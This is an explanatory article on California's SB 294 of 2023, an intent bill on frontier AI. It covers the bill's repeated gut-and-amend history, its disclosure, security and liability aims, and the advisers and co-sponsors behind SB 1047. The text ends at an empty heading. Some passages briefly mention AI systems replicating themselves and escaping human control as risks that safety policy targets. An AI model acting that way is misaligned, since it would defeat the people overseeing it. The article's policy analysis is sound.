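# California's SB 294 of 2023 and the Drafting of SB 1047

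## Intent bills and the three subjects of SB 294

On 13 September 2023 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published Senate Bill (SB) 294, which stated how California should regulate the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems but imposed no duties. On 7 February 2024 Wiener introduced SB 1047, a full bill on the same subject, with safety duties for AI developers and penalties for breaking them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a later Wiener bill that relies mostly on disclosure (MultiState, 2025).

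Wiener had written technology law before. In 2018 the Legislature passed his SB 822, which set net neutrality rules for California. He also carries bills on housing and health insurance, both of which come into the history of SB 294. He is still in the state Senate but will soon leave it. Torrez and Seldon (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* on 4 November 2026 that Chan had conceded the race for the San Francisco congressional seat that Nancy Pelosi vacates in January.

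In California, the author of a bill is the legislator who introduces and carries it. A sponsor is an outside organisation that backs the bill and often helps to write it. "Sponsor" is used loosely, however. The California State Assembly's *Glossary of Legislative Terms* also applies the word to legislators, and the bill-tracking service LegiScan lists only legislators as sponsors of SB 294. The office of the Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's own attorney, is responsible for drafting the text of every bill, whoever had the idea for it.

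A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, so the category changes as the field advances. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Wiener's 2023 framework was for companies working at the frontier, and would have applied its requirements based on the amount of computing power behind a model. SB 1047 later set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

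### What an intent bill does

An intent bill states what the Legislature means to enact later and changes no statute itself. Micheli (2022), in *How to Draft an Intent Bill*, describes it as a placeholder into which the author will later amend the real provisions, and notes that the statement of intent can be as vague or as exact as the author likes. One of his examples, an intent "to enact a bill relating to transportation", leaves the author free to do almost anything with roads, railways or buses. Another declares an intent to bring state tax law into line with particular federal changes to the research and development credit, so the reader knows fairly well what to expect.

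The better-known kind of placeholder is the spot bill, which amends a statute, but only trivially. Micheli (2026), in *Designating 'Spot' Bills in the California Legislature*, gives an example that amends the Civil Code, with edits that include changing "State" to "state". Spot bills are common in Sacramento. Micheli (2019), in *'Spot Bills' in the California Legislature*, counted more than 600 among the 1,799 bills that Assembly members had introduced by that year's deadline.

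Most intent bills exist because of the deadline for introducing bills. The California State Association of Counties explains in *Budget Spot Bills Banned by Courts* that legislators with a concept but no finished text introduce something in January or February, then work out the details with the interested parties. Wiener printed his statement in September, when he had no introduction deadline to meet, because he wanted comments. His office quoted him in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* as saying that the best way to get feedback on an idea was to "put legislative text in print". He planned to collect reactions through the autumn and move a fully developed policy in January. His office cited a single-payer health care bill, then in the Assembly, as another example of this approach.

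California has preprint bills for starting a discussion. A legislator publishes draft language as a preprint bill and may or may not introduce it afterwards. Wiener instead used a live bill, which had a bill number and could, at least in principle, go forward in the new year once he had filled it in.

The AI text would have done little by itself, and no developer would have had to do anything differently if it had become law. The Legislative Counsel's official summary, or digest, confirms how limited its effect would have been. Every digest ends with a key that shows, among other things, whether the bill must go to a fiscal committee because it would cost the state money. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 294* (2024), the January 2024 version with the old text struck out and the new text beside it, shows this entry changing from "no" under the AI text to "yes" under the text that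 replaced it.

The Legislature could not have passed SB 294 that September. According to a legal blog on JD Supra (2023), the last day for either house to pass bills that year was Thursday 14 September, the day after the AI text appeared. SB 294 had not yet left the Senate, so it would have needed to clear both houses within a day. The California Constitution also has a rule on publication, which the Legislature's joint rules for 2023–24 cite when they require an amended text from a conference committee to be on the Internet for 72 hours before either house takes it up. Wiener's office acknowledged the problem in its announcement and said the proposal would enter the regular process the following year.

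### Housing, AI and health insurance under one number

SB 294 began as a housing bill, which Wiener introduced on 2 February 2023 to change the law on floor area ratios. The ratio is a building's total floor space divided by the area of its lot, so a ratio of 1.0 allows 5,000 square feet of floor on a 5,000-square-foot lot. State law already forbade cities to set the limit below 1.0 for projects of three to seven homes, or below 1.25 for eight to ten. Wiener wanted to extend this rule to larger projects. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 294*, a page of the news organisation's bill tracker, the bill would have forbidden limits below 2.5 for projects of 11 to 20 homes and, for larger projects, below 1.25 for every ten homes, or 5.0 for a 40-home building.

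The housing version of SB 294 did not advance. LegiScan's *CA SB294* shows that the bill went to the Senate's governance and finance committee and its housing committee on 15 February 2023, then lists no entries for seven months. On 13 September, Wiener replaced the housing text with the AI statement. Californians call this a "gut and amend", in which a legislator replaces the whole text of a bill with text on another subject and keeps the number.

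*What Bill Drafting Guidance Do We Have from the California Legislature's Joint Rules?*, in the California Globe, explains that Joint Rule 9 requires an amendment to relate to the same subject as the original bill. Frontier AI is hard to relate to the bulk of apartment buildings. LegiScan lists "Senate rules suspended" on the day of the amendment but does not name the rules, so a link with Rule 9 is only a guess. The change was made as an author's amendment, which a house can adopt without a committee hearing. On 14 September the Senate took the bill away from the governance and finance committee and sent it back to the Rules Committee, which assigns bills to other committees. The bill stayed there for the rest of the year.

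The AI text stood in SB 294 for sixteen weeks. LegiScan has no hearing and no vote on it in that time.

On 3 January 2024 Wiener replaced the contents of the bill again, this time with a proposal about health insurers' refusals to pay for treatment. Patients in California can appeal such a refusal to the state's Independent Medical Review System, but they have to start the appeal themselves. Under the new SB 294 the appeal would have started automatically for patients up to the age of 26 who needed mental health or addiction care. An insurer that upheld its own refusal would have had 24 hours to send the file to the reviewers. To justify the change, the bill's findings cited the rate at which reviewers were overturning insurers' decisions about young people's mental health, which they put at 79 percent.

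In this form SB 294 moved quickly. The Senate's health committee approved it 9 to 2 on 10 January, the Senate Appropriations Committee 4 to 2 on 18 January, and the full Senate 31 to 7 on 29 January. The Assembly's health committee followed in June, 12 to 3. The Assembly Appropriations Committee then placed it on the suspense file, where the committee sets aside bills that cost money until it decides which may go on. On 15 August 2024 the committee held the bill. A held bill can in theory get another hearing, but SB 294 died when the two-year session ended in November.

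CalMatters accordingly labels SB 294 "Failed". The label is correct, but it is misleading for anyone who knows the number from the AI debate, especially because the AI digest is still on the same page. The proposal that failed in August 2024 was about insurance appeals. No committee or house ever voted on the AI proposal under this number. Wiener removed the AI text himself and brought the subject back five weeks later as SB 1047. The list of supporters can also mislead. LegiScan lists five other Democrats besides Wiener on SB 294, but the version of 3 January 2024 has only his name, so the others evidently joined the insurance bill.

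### Why the AI proposal moved to a new number

The calendar is the likeliest reason. This is an inference from dates and rules, and Wiener may have had others.

California's Legislature works in two-year sessions. Under Article IV, section 10(c) of the *California Constitution*, if a bill introduced in the first year has not passed its own house by 31 January of the second, that house can no longer pass it. SB 294 was introduced in February 2023, so the Senate had to pass it by 31 January 2024, whatever text it contained. In its calendar for 2024, the California State Assembly (2022) also gave policy committees until 12 January to approve first-year bills that would cost the state money, and all committees until 19 January to send first-year bills to the floor.

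A full AI bill would therefore have had to be ready for its first hearing within days of the Legislature's return on 3 January. In September Wiener had hoped for something like that timetable, but SB 1047 was introduced on 7 February, a week after the constitutional deadline. The California State Senate's *Senate Weekly History* (2024) for 1 February stops at SB 1010, so the new bill did not yet have its number. A bill introduced in 2024 had no January deadline. The last day for introductions was 16 February, according to the California State Senate's *2024 Senate Legislative Deadlines* (2024). If the drafters needed more time after New Year, introducing a new bill was the obvious way to get it.

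Wiener could instead have asked the Senate to pass the bare statement of intent in January and added the provisions later in the Assembly. Senators would have voted on a text that imposed no duties, and would have seen the full provisions only when the bill returned for them to approve the Assembly's changes. A new bill with ordinary hearings in both houses looks like the better choice for such a contentious proposal, though there is no sign of whether Wiener weighed the two options.

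The deadline explains why the AI text could leave SB 294, and another Wiener bill, SB 238, helps explain why insurance appeals replaced it. LegiScan's *CA SB238* shows that he introduced that bill, which concerned independent medical review, on 24 January 2023. The Senate passed it 32 to 7 that May, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it on 1 September, twelve days before the AI text appeared. The later version of SB 294 has the same title as SB 238 and includes both code sections that SB 238 would have added. So in January 2024 Wiener had a text that the Senate had approved eight months before and a bill number that would soon expire. With the insurance text, SB 294 met each of the three January deadlines with one or two days to spare.

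Wiener may also have had a procedural reason to avoid putting the insurance proposal in a new bill. Joint Rule 54(c), as Capitol Weekly explains in *Can a legislator re-introduce the same bill next year?*, bars a member from authoring a bill with substantially the same effect as one the member has already introduced in the same session. Amending an existing bill avoids this restriction. But the Rules Committee can waive the rule, and by custom both houses compare a new bill only with the earlier one as first introduced. SB 294 was a convenient place for the insurance text, but Wiener had amended SB 238 five times, so he could probably have put the latest version into a new bill without breaking the rule. Using a different bill did not help in the end, since the committee that held SB 238 in 2023 also held SB 294 in 2024.

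### The same device in 2025

Wiener used an intent bill again after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was a single sentence when he introduced it on 7 January 2025. It declared an intent to enact safeguards for the development of frontier models and to build the state's capacity to use AI, possibly drawing on the findings of a working group on frontier models that the governor had set up. By Micheli's distinction, this was a broad intent bill, and it committed Wiener to far less than the AI text of 2023 had.

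SB 53 was also better timed. Wiener introduced it on its own subject at the start of a two-year session, which gave him more than a year before the January deadline that SB 294 had faced within months. He put the full provisions into the same bill, so the law Newsom signed kept the number of the one-sentence original.

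## What SB 294 proposed in September 2023

The AI text of SB 294 was less than three pages long, according to TIME, but much longer than the single sentence that later opened SB 53. The struck-out wording in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB294* (2024) has six findings about AI, followed by five aims for later legislation. Wiener's office called the proposal the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act, a title that does not appear in the bill.

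### The findings

Findings explain why a legislature is acting. In the first two, the Legislature would have noted that large language models, which learn to produce text from huge quantities of it, could already pass the bar exam, imitate a particular person's writing and produce working computer code. It would also have noted that AI might bring benefits such as better and wider access to medical care, education, mental health services and translation.

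The third finding concerned misuse. It covered automated cybercrime, propaganda, the design of biological weapons and large-scale social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). According to the finding, companies had already released language models with early versions of such dangerous abilities, despite guardrails meant to prevent them, and leading experts could neither fully explain how frontier models carry out complex tasks nor thoroughly predict what later versions would be able to do. Much of the bill depends on that last claim, because if a developer cannot predict what a larger model will do, a single check at release comes too late for any danger that arises earlier.

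In the fourth finding, the Legislature would have declared its concern about "dangerous or even catastrophic unintended consequences" from developing or deploying future frontier models. The word "unintended" extended this concern beyond criminals and hostile states to models that cause harm nobody intended. The bill does not explain how such a catastrophe would happen.

The fifth finding was that legislators should anticipate AI's risks rather than wait for them, because of AI's "unique potential for self-reinforcing feedback loops". The bill doesn't explain these loops, but the idea is usually that AI systems help people build better AI systems, which speeds up development. Katja Grace, lead researcher at the research group AI Impacts, gave the same reason in the press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describing AI development as "poised to fuel its own acceleration". Wiener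 pointed to social media, which he thought society had adopted before evaluating the risks.

In the sixth finding, the Legislature would have acknowledged that safety measures might concentrate power in a few corporations, hold back innovation, or make useful technology more expensive and harder to get. This is a problem for a bill built on reporting duties, because large companies can pay for lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones. Wiener's main answer was to limit the disclosure duties to the most advanced models, which only a handful of well-funded companies could afford to train in 2023.

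### What a developer would have had to disclose

Wiener's first aim, by far the longest, was to set standards for the "safe development, secure deployment, and responsible scaling" of frontier models through disclosure. The duties would have applied to models trained with more than a threshold amount of compute. The Legislature or a public agency, new or existing, would set the threshold later, and it was intended to cover only models at the cutting edge.

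Computing power is a practical trigger because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but a fixed threshold goes out of date. Wiener's office cited analyses in which the effective computation behind the largest AI systems had doubled about every 3.4 months for much of the previous decade, which is more than an elevenfold increase each year. At that pace, a fixed threshold would soon cover models well behind the frontier. Somebody would have to keep raising it, and an agency could do this more quickly than the Legislature.

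The bill does not define "frontier" either, as the law firm Akin pointed out in *California Senate Bill 294* (2023). The firm quoted a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, under which a frontier model must exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that definition covers only the next generation of models. Wiener's phrase, "the cutting edge of current capabilities", also includes the best models already in use.

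The list of possible disclosures opens with the words "may include, but is not limited to", so none of them was certain and others could have joined them. A developer might have had to submit:

- a concrete plan for responsible scaling, whenever it was going to use more training compute than the largest models then available;
- a detailed analysis of the risks to public safety, from malicious use and from unintended consequences;
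- the safeguards it had in place to lower those risks;
- an analysis of whether some levels of capability would be too much for its current safeguards;
- the tests it ran to get early warning of such capabilities, and how often it ran them;
- a roadmap of how its safeguards would need to improve if the risks grew.

The state could have demanded this evidence before development began, at checkpoints during very large training runs, and at regular intervals as tools and fine-tuning techniques improved. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model, which the developer can test before continuing the training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which can give an existing model new abilities at little cost.

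The quality of the evidence would have varied considerably by stage. Before training there is no model to test, so a developer could offer only forecasts, probably based on smaller models, and the third finding had already cast doubt on such forecasts. Checkpoints would have given the state firmer evidence. But the bill has no rule on whether training must stop while officials study the results, and a developer midway through an expensive run would not want to wait. It is also unclear whether the regular intervals continue after release. The mention of tools and fine-tuning suggests that they do, since much of that work happens on finished models.

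A "reviewing body" would read the submissions and could further audit any laboratory whose analysis was not satisfactory. A laboratory that wrote an excellent analysis of a dangerous model might therefore not have been audited. This part of the bill also gives the reviewers no power to halt training or block a release. Wiener could have added one later, because the bill's aim covers "standards and requirements" in general, but he sketched only a reporting system in detail. The idea survived in SB 53, which, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains, requires developers of the largest models to produce standardized safety frameworks.

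### Responsible scaling in September 2023

Wiener used the term "responsible scaling" without defining it, though few people outside AI safety research knew it at the time. The fullest early explanation is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published on 26 September, thirteen days after the bill. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It defines a responsible scaling policy as one that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to deploy models or build more capable ones until those protections improve.

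METR illustrates this with the example of a biological weapon. Suppose a developer's tests show that a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the necessary laboratory work. The developer can carry on if it has safeguards that reliably stop users from getting such help, and security good enough to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it lacks the safeguards, it must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it lacks the security, it must protect the weights as well as it can and build no more models with that ability until its security is good enough.

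Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the first company to publish such a policy, according to AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)?*. It published the policy on 19 September, six days after Wiener published SB 294. Wiener was therefore proposing to make companies submit a kind of plan that no company had yet published. The idea was older than both documents. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) credited a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which Wiener's office had consulted on the bill. METR cited a California state senator's press release as one of the public discussions of responsible scaling.

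Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed its own Claude 2 at level 2, for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no significant risk of catastrophe yet. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, which Anthropic defined as a 50 percent success rate on a set of test tasks. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level. In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) compared this approach to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before they sell a product, and hoped that policymakers would find "useful inspiration" in it.

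METR lists five components of a good policy, and most of them have a close match among the disclosures in SB 294.

| Component in METR's list | What it covers | Nearest provision in SB 294 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe | Analysis of capability levels that current safeguards could not handle |
| Protections | Measures needed to contain catastrophic risks | Account of the safeguards in place |
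| Evaluation | Procedures for catching early warning signs | Account of the tests and their frequency |
| Response | Readiness to pause if protections cannot keep up | Roadmap for better safeguards, with no mention of a pause |
| Accountability | Ways for outsiders to check that the developer keeps its commitments | Audits by the reviewing body |

The match is too close to be a coincidence, given that the bill came first and Wiener's office had talked to Christiano's organisation. The biggest difference is that the bill did not explicitly require a pause. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) wrote that a good policy lays out specific conditions under which development would have to stop. An official could perhaps have read this requirement into the bill's phrase "concrete plans for responsible scaling", but a developer could just as well have submitted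 a plan without any stopping point and argued that it complied.

SB 294 also defined "scaling" more narrowly than METR, which includes better tools, prompting and fine-tuning, and Anthropic, which includes better algorithms. The bill would have required a scaling plan only when a developer exceeded the training compute of the largest existing models. A company that matched that amount but made a far more capable model through better algorithms would have scaled by Anthropic's definition without needing a scaling plan. The bill's other disclosures could still have covered the new model.

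Christiano was fairly optimistic in his support for the bill, arguing in Wiener's press release that California could require such policies "without meaningfully slowing down innovation". In the October essay he wrote that governments which shared his view of the risk should already have policies that would often lead to temporary pauses or slowdowns. The two statements are compatible if the first is about disclosure alone and the second about stronger rules, but they give a reader different ideas of how much responsible scaling would slow development. He also thought that a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold and still leave a lot of it, and he doubted that "responsible" was the right word. One commenter on the essay went much further, objecting that the policies assumed companies could manage the risks of further scaling at all, and that such policies would help companies capture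 their regulators.

METR and Christiano both held that voluntary policies could not replace regulation. METR particularly feared that careful developers would slow down while careless ones raced ahead, so it suggested a clause that would let a company keep scaling in that situation if it openly admitted that this was no longer safe. A state law would have reduced the problem by placing the same duties on every frontier developer in the California market, but it would not have improved the tests. METR warned that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of finding measures that gave reliable warnings without constant false alarms.

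### Security and liability

The bill's second aim was high standards of precaution against harm to society, including in information security. Frontier models would need protection from "advanced persistent threats", the security term for skilled attackers who pursue one target for months or years. The bill expressly included foreign states among these attackers.

This was a very high standard for 2023. At level 3, which Anthropic was still preparing to meet, the company aimed to make non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights and to prevent states from doing so without significant expense. Christiano expected security against motivated states to be "extremely difficult to achieve" and placed it at level 4, which Anthropic had not yet defined. If Wiener had made his aim a strict requirement for every frontier model, probably no developer could have complied. The bill doesn't specify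 how much protection is enough, so it could allow a milder requirement.

The other part was liability for anyone who failed to take "appropriate precautions" against malicious uses and unintended consequences that threaten public safety. Later legislation or agency guidance would spell out the precautions. Developers might also have had to retain data so that investigators could determine a model's role in a damaging incident. A court could have divided the blame between a criminal and a company that "foreseeably made powerful AI systems available" to the criminal without appropriate safeguards.

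This wording is hard to apply to a developer that publishes its model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, and users can strip out many of its safeguards. The developer can foresee that some users will be criminals, but not which ones. Wiener's text supports two readings. If foreseeing misuse in general is enough, publishing a frontier model's weights becomes very risky, and the smaller companies and academics who rely on free models lose out, which is the sort of side effect the sixth finding warned about. If the developer must have foreseen misuse by a particular person, the clause would hardly ever apply to published weights.

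The bill also left open how severe the harm had to be, referring to "significant harm" without giving a figure. Anthropic's policy, which covered only catastrophes, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. SB 1047 would later need a list of harms and a dollar amount.

### Cloud customers, jobs and CalCompute

Under the third aim, commercial cloud companies would have had to follow "prudent Know Your Customer practices" for any service powerful enough to develop the most advanced models. Banks have long had to check who their customers are, and Wiener wanted a similar check for computing power. The first aim relies on developers to come forward, and this check could reveal those that don't, because they may still have to rent computers. It would miss a company that owns its data centres, however, and the one-sentence provision doesn't specify what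 the cloud company must record or whom it must tell.

The fourth aim was to keep the economic effects of highly capable AI from worsening inequality and "painful workforce dislocation", and to spread the gains widely. The bill mentions "additional steps" but does not name any. Taxes, retraining and payments to displaced workers would all have fit that description.

Wiener's fifth aim was to advance research on safe AI through California's public universities and community colleges, with the help of a state research cloud he called CalCompute. His office said the idea came from a Stanford proposal for a national cloud, and described CalCompute as a computing cluster for researchers and smaller developers. The bill is vaguer. It describes CalCompute as a collaboration between academics, policymakers and industry experts "from large institutions", and does not specify who may use the machines,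 who pays for them, or how large they should be. The clause does not mention small companies, the group that the sixth finding suggests should benefit most.

### The bill and the press release

Wiener's office described the proposal as if the decisions had already been made. According to its press release, AI laboratories "would be required" to practise responsible scaling by testing their models rigorously, whereas under the bill a future law might require them to report which tests they run. A laboratory that ran few tests and admitted it would have fallen short of the standard in the press release, but would not clearly have violated the bill's disclosure provisions. The press release also said companies would state how they would respond to warning signs of danger, which is closer to METR's "response" component than the bill's roadmap is.

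One passage in the release says the bill would hold developers responsible for "damages caused by foreseeable safety risks". Under the bill, liability depended on a failure to take appropriate precautions. If a developer foresaw a risk and did everything reasonable to prevent it, but harm still occurred, it might have to pay under the release's wording, though probably not under the bill. The release uses the bill's test elsewhere, so the broader phrase may just be imprecise.

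The release and the bill also differ on geography. The release refers to developing AI safely within California's borders, while the bill refers to frontier models "in the California market". Only the bill's description covers a company that trains its model in Texas and sells access to it in San Francisco. This broader scope was much more ambitious, and it fits Wiener's comment to TIME that rules set in California would have a global impact.

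The press release omits the part of the second aim about protecting models from theft. It also omits the entire fourth aim, on inequality and jobs, although Wiener did name labor leaders among the people he wanted to hear from. It presents the remaining proposals more firmly than the bill does.

### What Wiener left undecided

Wiener was more tentative in an interview with TIME on 12 September, the day before the bill appeared. He wanted state lawmakers to choose the compute threshold, although the bill also allowed an agency to do it. He had not decided whether liability should fall on companies or on individual employees. "I don't want to prejudge that," he said, but he wanted companies and laboratories to have a real incentive to take the matter seriously. Either choice would create a real incentive, but a rich company may treat damages as a cost of business, while an engineer who faces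 personal liability may refuse to work on a risky model or avoid writing down doubts about it.

The third open question was who would enforce the law. Wiener admitted that the state could not yet audit AI systems or fully enforce his proposal. "I don't think there's an agency that, tomorrow, could implement this," he said. California could expand an existing agency's mandate or create a new agency, and SB 1047 would later propose a new office. Government Technology ran a San Francisco Chronicle story under the headline *California Bill Could Create Agency to Regulate AI*, but SB 294 contains only scattered references to the subject. It mentions an "existing or new public agency" that might set the compute threshold, a reviewing body with power to audit, and agency guidance on precautions, without specifying whether these are the same organisation.

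Wiener told TIME that the choice of agency would be up to Governor Newsom. Earlier that month, Newsom had signed an executive order calling for a "measured approach" to AI that would reduce its risks while California remained "the world's AI leader".

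## Who was consulted, who sponsored the bill and who wrote it

People outside the Legislature could influence Wiener's AI bills by advising his office, sponsoring a bill, or writing the text themselves. In the fight over SB 1047, people often confused these roles, saying that a group known to have advised Wiener had written his bill.

### The dinners and salons of 2023

Wiener traces the bill to early 2023. He told Kelsey Piper (2024), a journalist at Vox, that he started talking with AI technologists and startup founders, and that some of the ideas formed at "a series of salons and dinners". Michaël Trazzi (2025), in *Things I Learned Making The SB-1047 Documentary*, writes that Wiener was discussing AI safety as early as March 2023.

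Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025) discussed the same history on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law, after SB 53 became law. In this version, technologists Wiener trusted, some at AI laboratories and some running startups, approached him to talk about safety. At the dinners they discussed what AI could do, but they also worried that everyone was relying on non-binding pledges from the laboratories, and they wanted to consider legislation. Leading developers made the best-known of these pledges at the White House in July 2023, so the technologists probably raised this worry at the later dinners.

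Wiener remembers the salon guests as "really impressive AI minds". Cade Metz and Cecilia Kang described them as young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers in an August 2024 New York Times story, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Both descriptions could fit the same evenings, and neither includes a guest list. People who invite a senator to dinner to discuss AI safety are probably already worried about it, so the salons were unlikely to give him a cross-section of the industry.

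At least one conversation took place in Wiener's office. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and supported SB 1047, reports that someone asked a former girlfriend of his to explain AI risk to a state senator. Alexander does not say who asked her. She worked out her pitch on the drive there, and a few months later she heard that the senator had taken it to heart and was thinking about how he could help.

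### The advisers on SB 294

When Senator Scott Wiener published SB 294 in September 2023, he said he had consulted "a broad array of experts in industry and academia". His office named only one organisation it had consulted, Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and gave no details of the consultation. Christiano's staff may have commented on a draft, explained responsible scaling to Wiener's aides, or suggested wording. The bill closely matches METR's list, so Christiano's staff probably supplied at least the idea.

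The press release also quoted Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Roy Bahat, the head of the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta. The office did not claim to have consulted either of them, and being quoted is weaker evidence of influence than being consulted. Grace had evidently read the bill, because she praised its "many sensible and promising preparations". Bahat, the only investor quoted, said in a tweet that he was pleased that both the Legislature and the governor were taking AI regulation seriously. He wanted more public money for research and "appropriate limits on AI", but he did not discuss any of the bill's provisions. Christiano and Grace, who commented on the bill's substance, both came from AI safety research, then a small field.

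The release listed no sponsors. According to Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at one of the later co-sponsors, Wiener looked for sponsors only after the intent bill was out. Calvin told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that Wiener wanted groups that could turn the outline into detailed legislation. Trazzi also describes the intent bill as a way to gather co-sponsors. SB 294 was therefore a way to find co-sponsors as well as to collect comments, and it worked much better for finding co-sponsors.

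### The consultation promised for the autumn

Most of what is known about the consultation Wiener had promised for the autumn comes from his own recollection on *Scaling Laws* two years later. He said he texted a link to SB 294 to venture capitalists, senior technology people and others, including some he knew would dislike it, and asked to meet them. "You could hear a pin drop," he said. He attributed the silence to people being busy running their companies.

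Wiener then sent a draft of SB 1047 to several people before introducing it. He declined to name them but said they included people who later opposed the bill. Some did not really respond. Others told him the draft looked reasonable, but some of them later came out against it.

If Wiener's account is accurate, it weakens the complaint that the bill took the industry by surprise. But he gave it when asked about the accusation that he had been "too insular", and it is hard to check. He did not say how many people received the draft, how long they had to read it, or what they wrote back. There is apparently no published set of comments on SB 294, nor any account of meetings with labor leaders that autumn, although Wiener had promised to involve them.

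The weak response is easy to believe, partly because SB 294 contained little to object to. It had no figure for its compute threshold, no list of harms and no penalties. An investor who received the link could reasonably have decided to wait for a detailed bill. The private draft of SB 1047 was a much better test of opinion, but only the people Wiener picked could respond to it.

Wiener also remembered the first three months after he introduced SB 1047 as nearly silent, which is true of startups and investors but not of the whole industry. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), groups representing the largest technology companies opposed the bill from its unveiling in February. In its analysis that spring, the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the technology trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry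 associations as opponents.

The consultation widened considerably once the startups noticed the bill. Wiener held a town hall on 30 May 2024 and hosted a separate roundtable for founders. At the town hall, Ari Kagan, an AI consultant working with him, answered questions about enforcement. OpenAI raised concerns in meetings with Wiener's office, while Google and Meta sent letters. Anthropic asked for various changes, and Calvin estimated that Wiener made "a good fraction" of them. Wiener also amended the bill for open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify.

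Some of the people Wiener heard from thought he had not listened. Chris Lengerich, the founder of Context Fund, told Bloomberg Law that he and others had talked with Wiener's office early on, and went public when they felt it was not taking the community's concerns seriously. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, Sharon Goldman (2024) reported a similar complaint from Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team. Ng had given Wiener his views in a call, but Wiener "didn't say much" and the later changes did not address Ng's concerns. Wiener told Goldman that the process had been "fairly collaborative" and that he had accepted some of the industry's amendments and disagreed with others.

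These statements are compatible. Wiener changed many provisions but kept the basic design, in which developers of very large models owe safety duties to the state. Ng objected to that design and wanted rules on harmful applications, such as a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography. No amendment to the safety tests could have met his objection.

### The three co-sponsors

Senator Scott Wiener's office named the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California as sponsors of SB 1047 in its February 2024 press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*. The three groups wanted different things from the bill.

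**The Center for AI Safety Action Fund** is the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco research non-profit directed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks. CAIS is best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. American tax law limits how much lobbying a charity like CAIS may do, but an affiliate with a different tax status can lobby freely. On Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast episode from May 2024, Calvin said that CAIS created the fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept contacting it for help.

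Accounts differ on whether Wiener asked the fund to co-sponsor before or after it was created. Calvin later told the technology publication Pirate Wires that the fund came into being after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". According to the publication's correction, Wiener first contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the fund, and Wiener then asked the fund to co-sponsor. In both versions, Wiener's interest came before the fund existed, which makes it hard to describe the fund as a lobby that sought out a senator.

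Calvin wanted to continue the work of President Biden's executive order on AI. He listed three dangers from the order: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, severe cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. He saw the bill as a way to turn the companies' voluntary promises into law. Hendrycks pointed out that a future president could rescind an executive order, and Donald Trump rescinded Biden's in January 2025. Biden had signed it on 30 October 2023, almost seven weeks after SB 294 appeared, so anything SB 1047 took from the order dates from when Wiener was turning the outline into a full bill.

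**Encode Justice** is a youth organisation that campaigns on AI. Its founder and president, Sneha Revanur, said in the February release that the bill would protect "our generation and future generations" of Californians from the risks of large AI systems. She also welcomed the "youth input embedded in this landmark bill", but did not say which parts came from young people. According to Alexander, a group of teenagers started the organisation and built it up to about a thousand members over four years.

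Encode Justice's documented contribution is political. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, defended the bill in the press and admitted to Goldman that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive. Late in the campaign, the group recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which gave the bill supporters well outside AI research. Encode Justice may also have worked on the text, but nobody has described it doing so.

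Economic Security California cared most about who would benefit from AI. Its director, Teri Olle, complained in the February release that "a handful of corporate actors" dominated the market. She praised CalCompute as a way to use AI for health care, technology and disaster response, and did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Her organisation therefore does not fit well with the theory that a single movement worried about human extinction was behind the whole bill.

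Sources differ on the name of this co-sponsor. The Senate Judiciary Committee calls it Economic Security California Action, as does Calvin in one interview. In another interview he called it the Economic Security Project, and Alexander calls it Economic Security Project Action. The Economic Security Project is a national organisation, and Economic Security California appears to be its state arm, with "Action" marking the affiliates that lobby. The committee's version is the safest to use because it comes from the official analysis of SB 1047.

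Alexander writes that this group came up with CalCompute and that, "apparently", "someone made some kind of deal" to combine its wish list with that of the AI safety groups. The dates don't fit this account well, because Wiener had already put CalCompute next to the safety provisions in SB 294, before he is known to have had any co-sponsors. The group may have spoken to him earlier than the record shows, or he may have combined the two subjects himself and then found a sponsor for each.

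### Who drafted SB 1047

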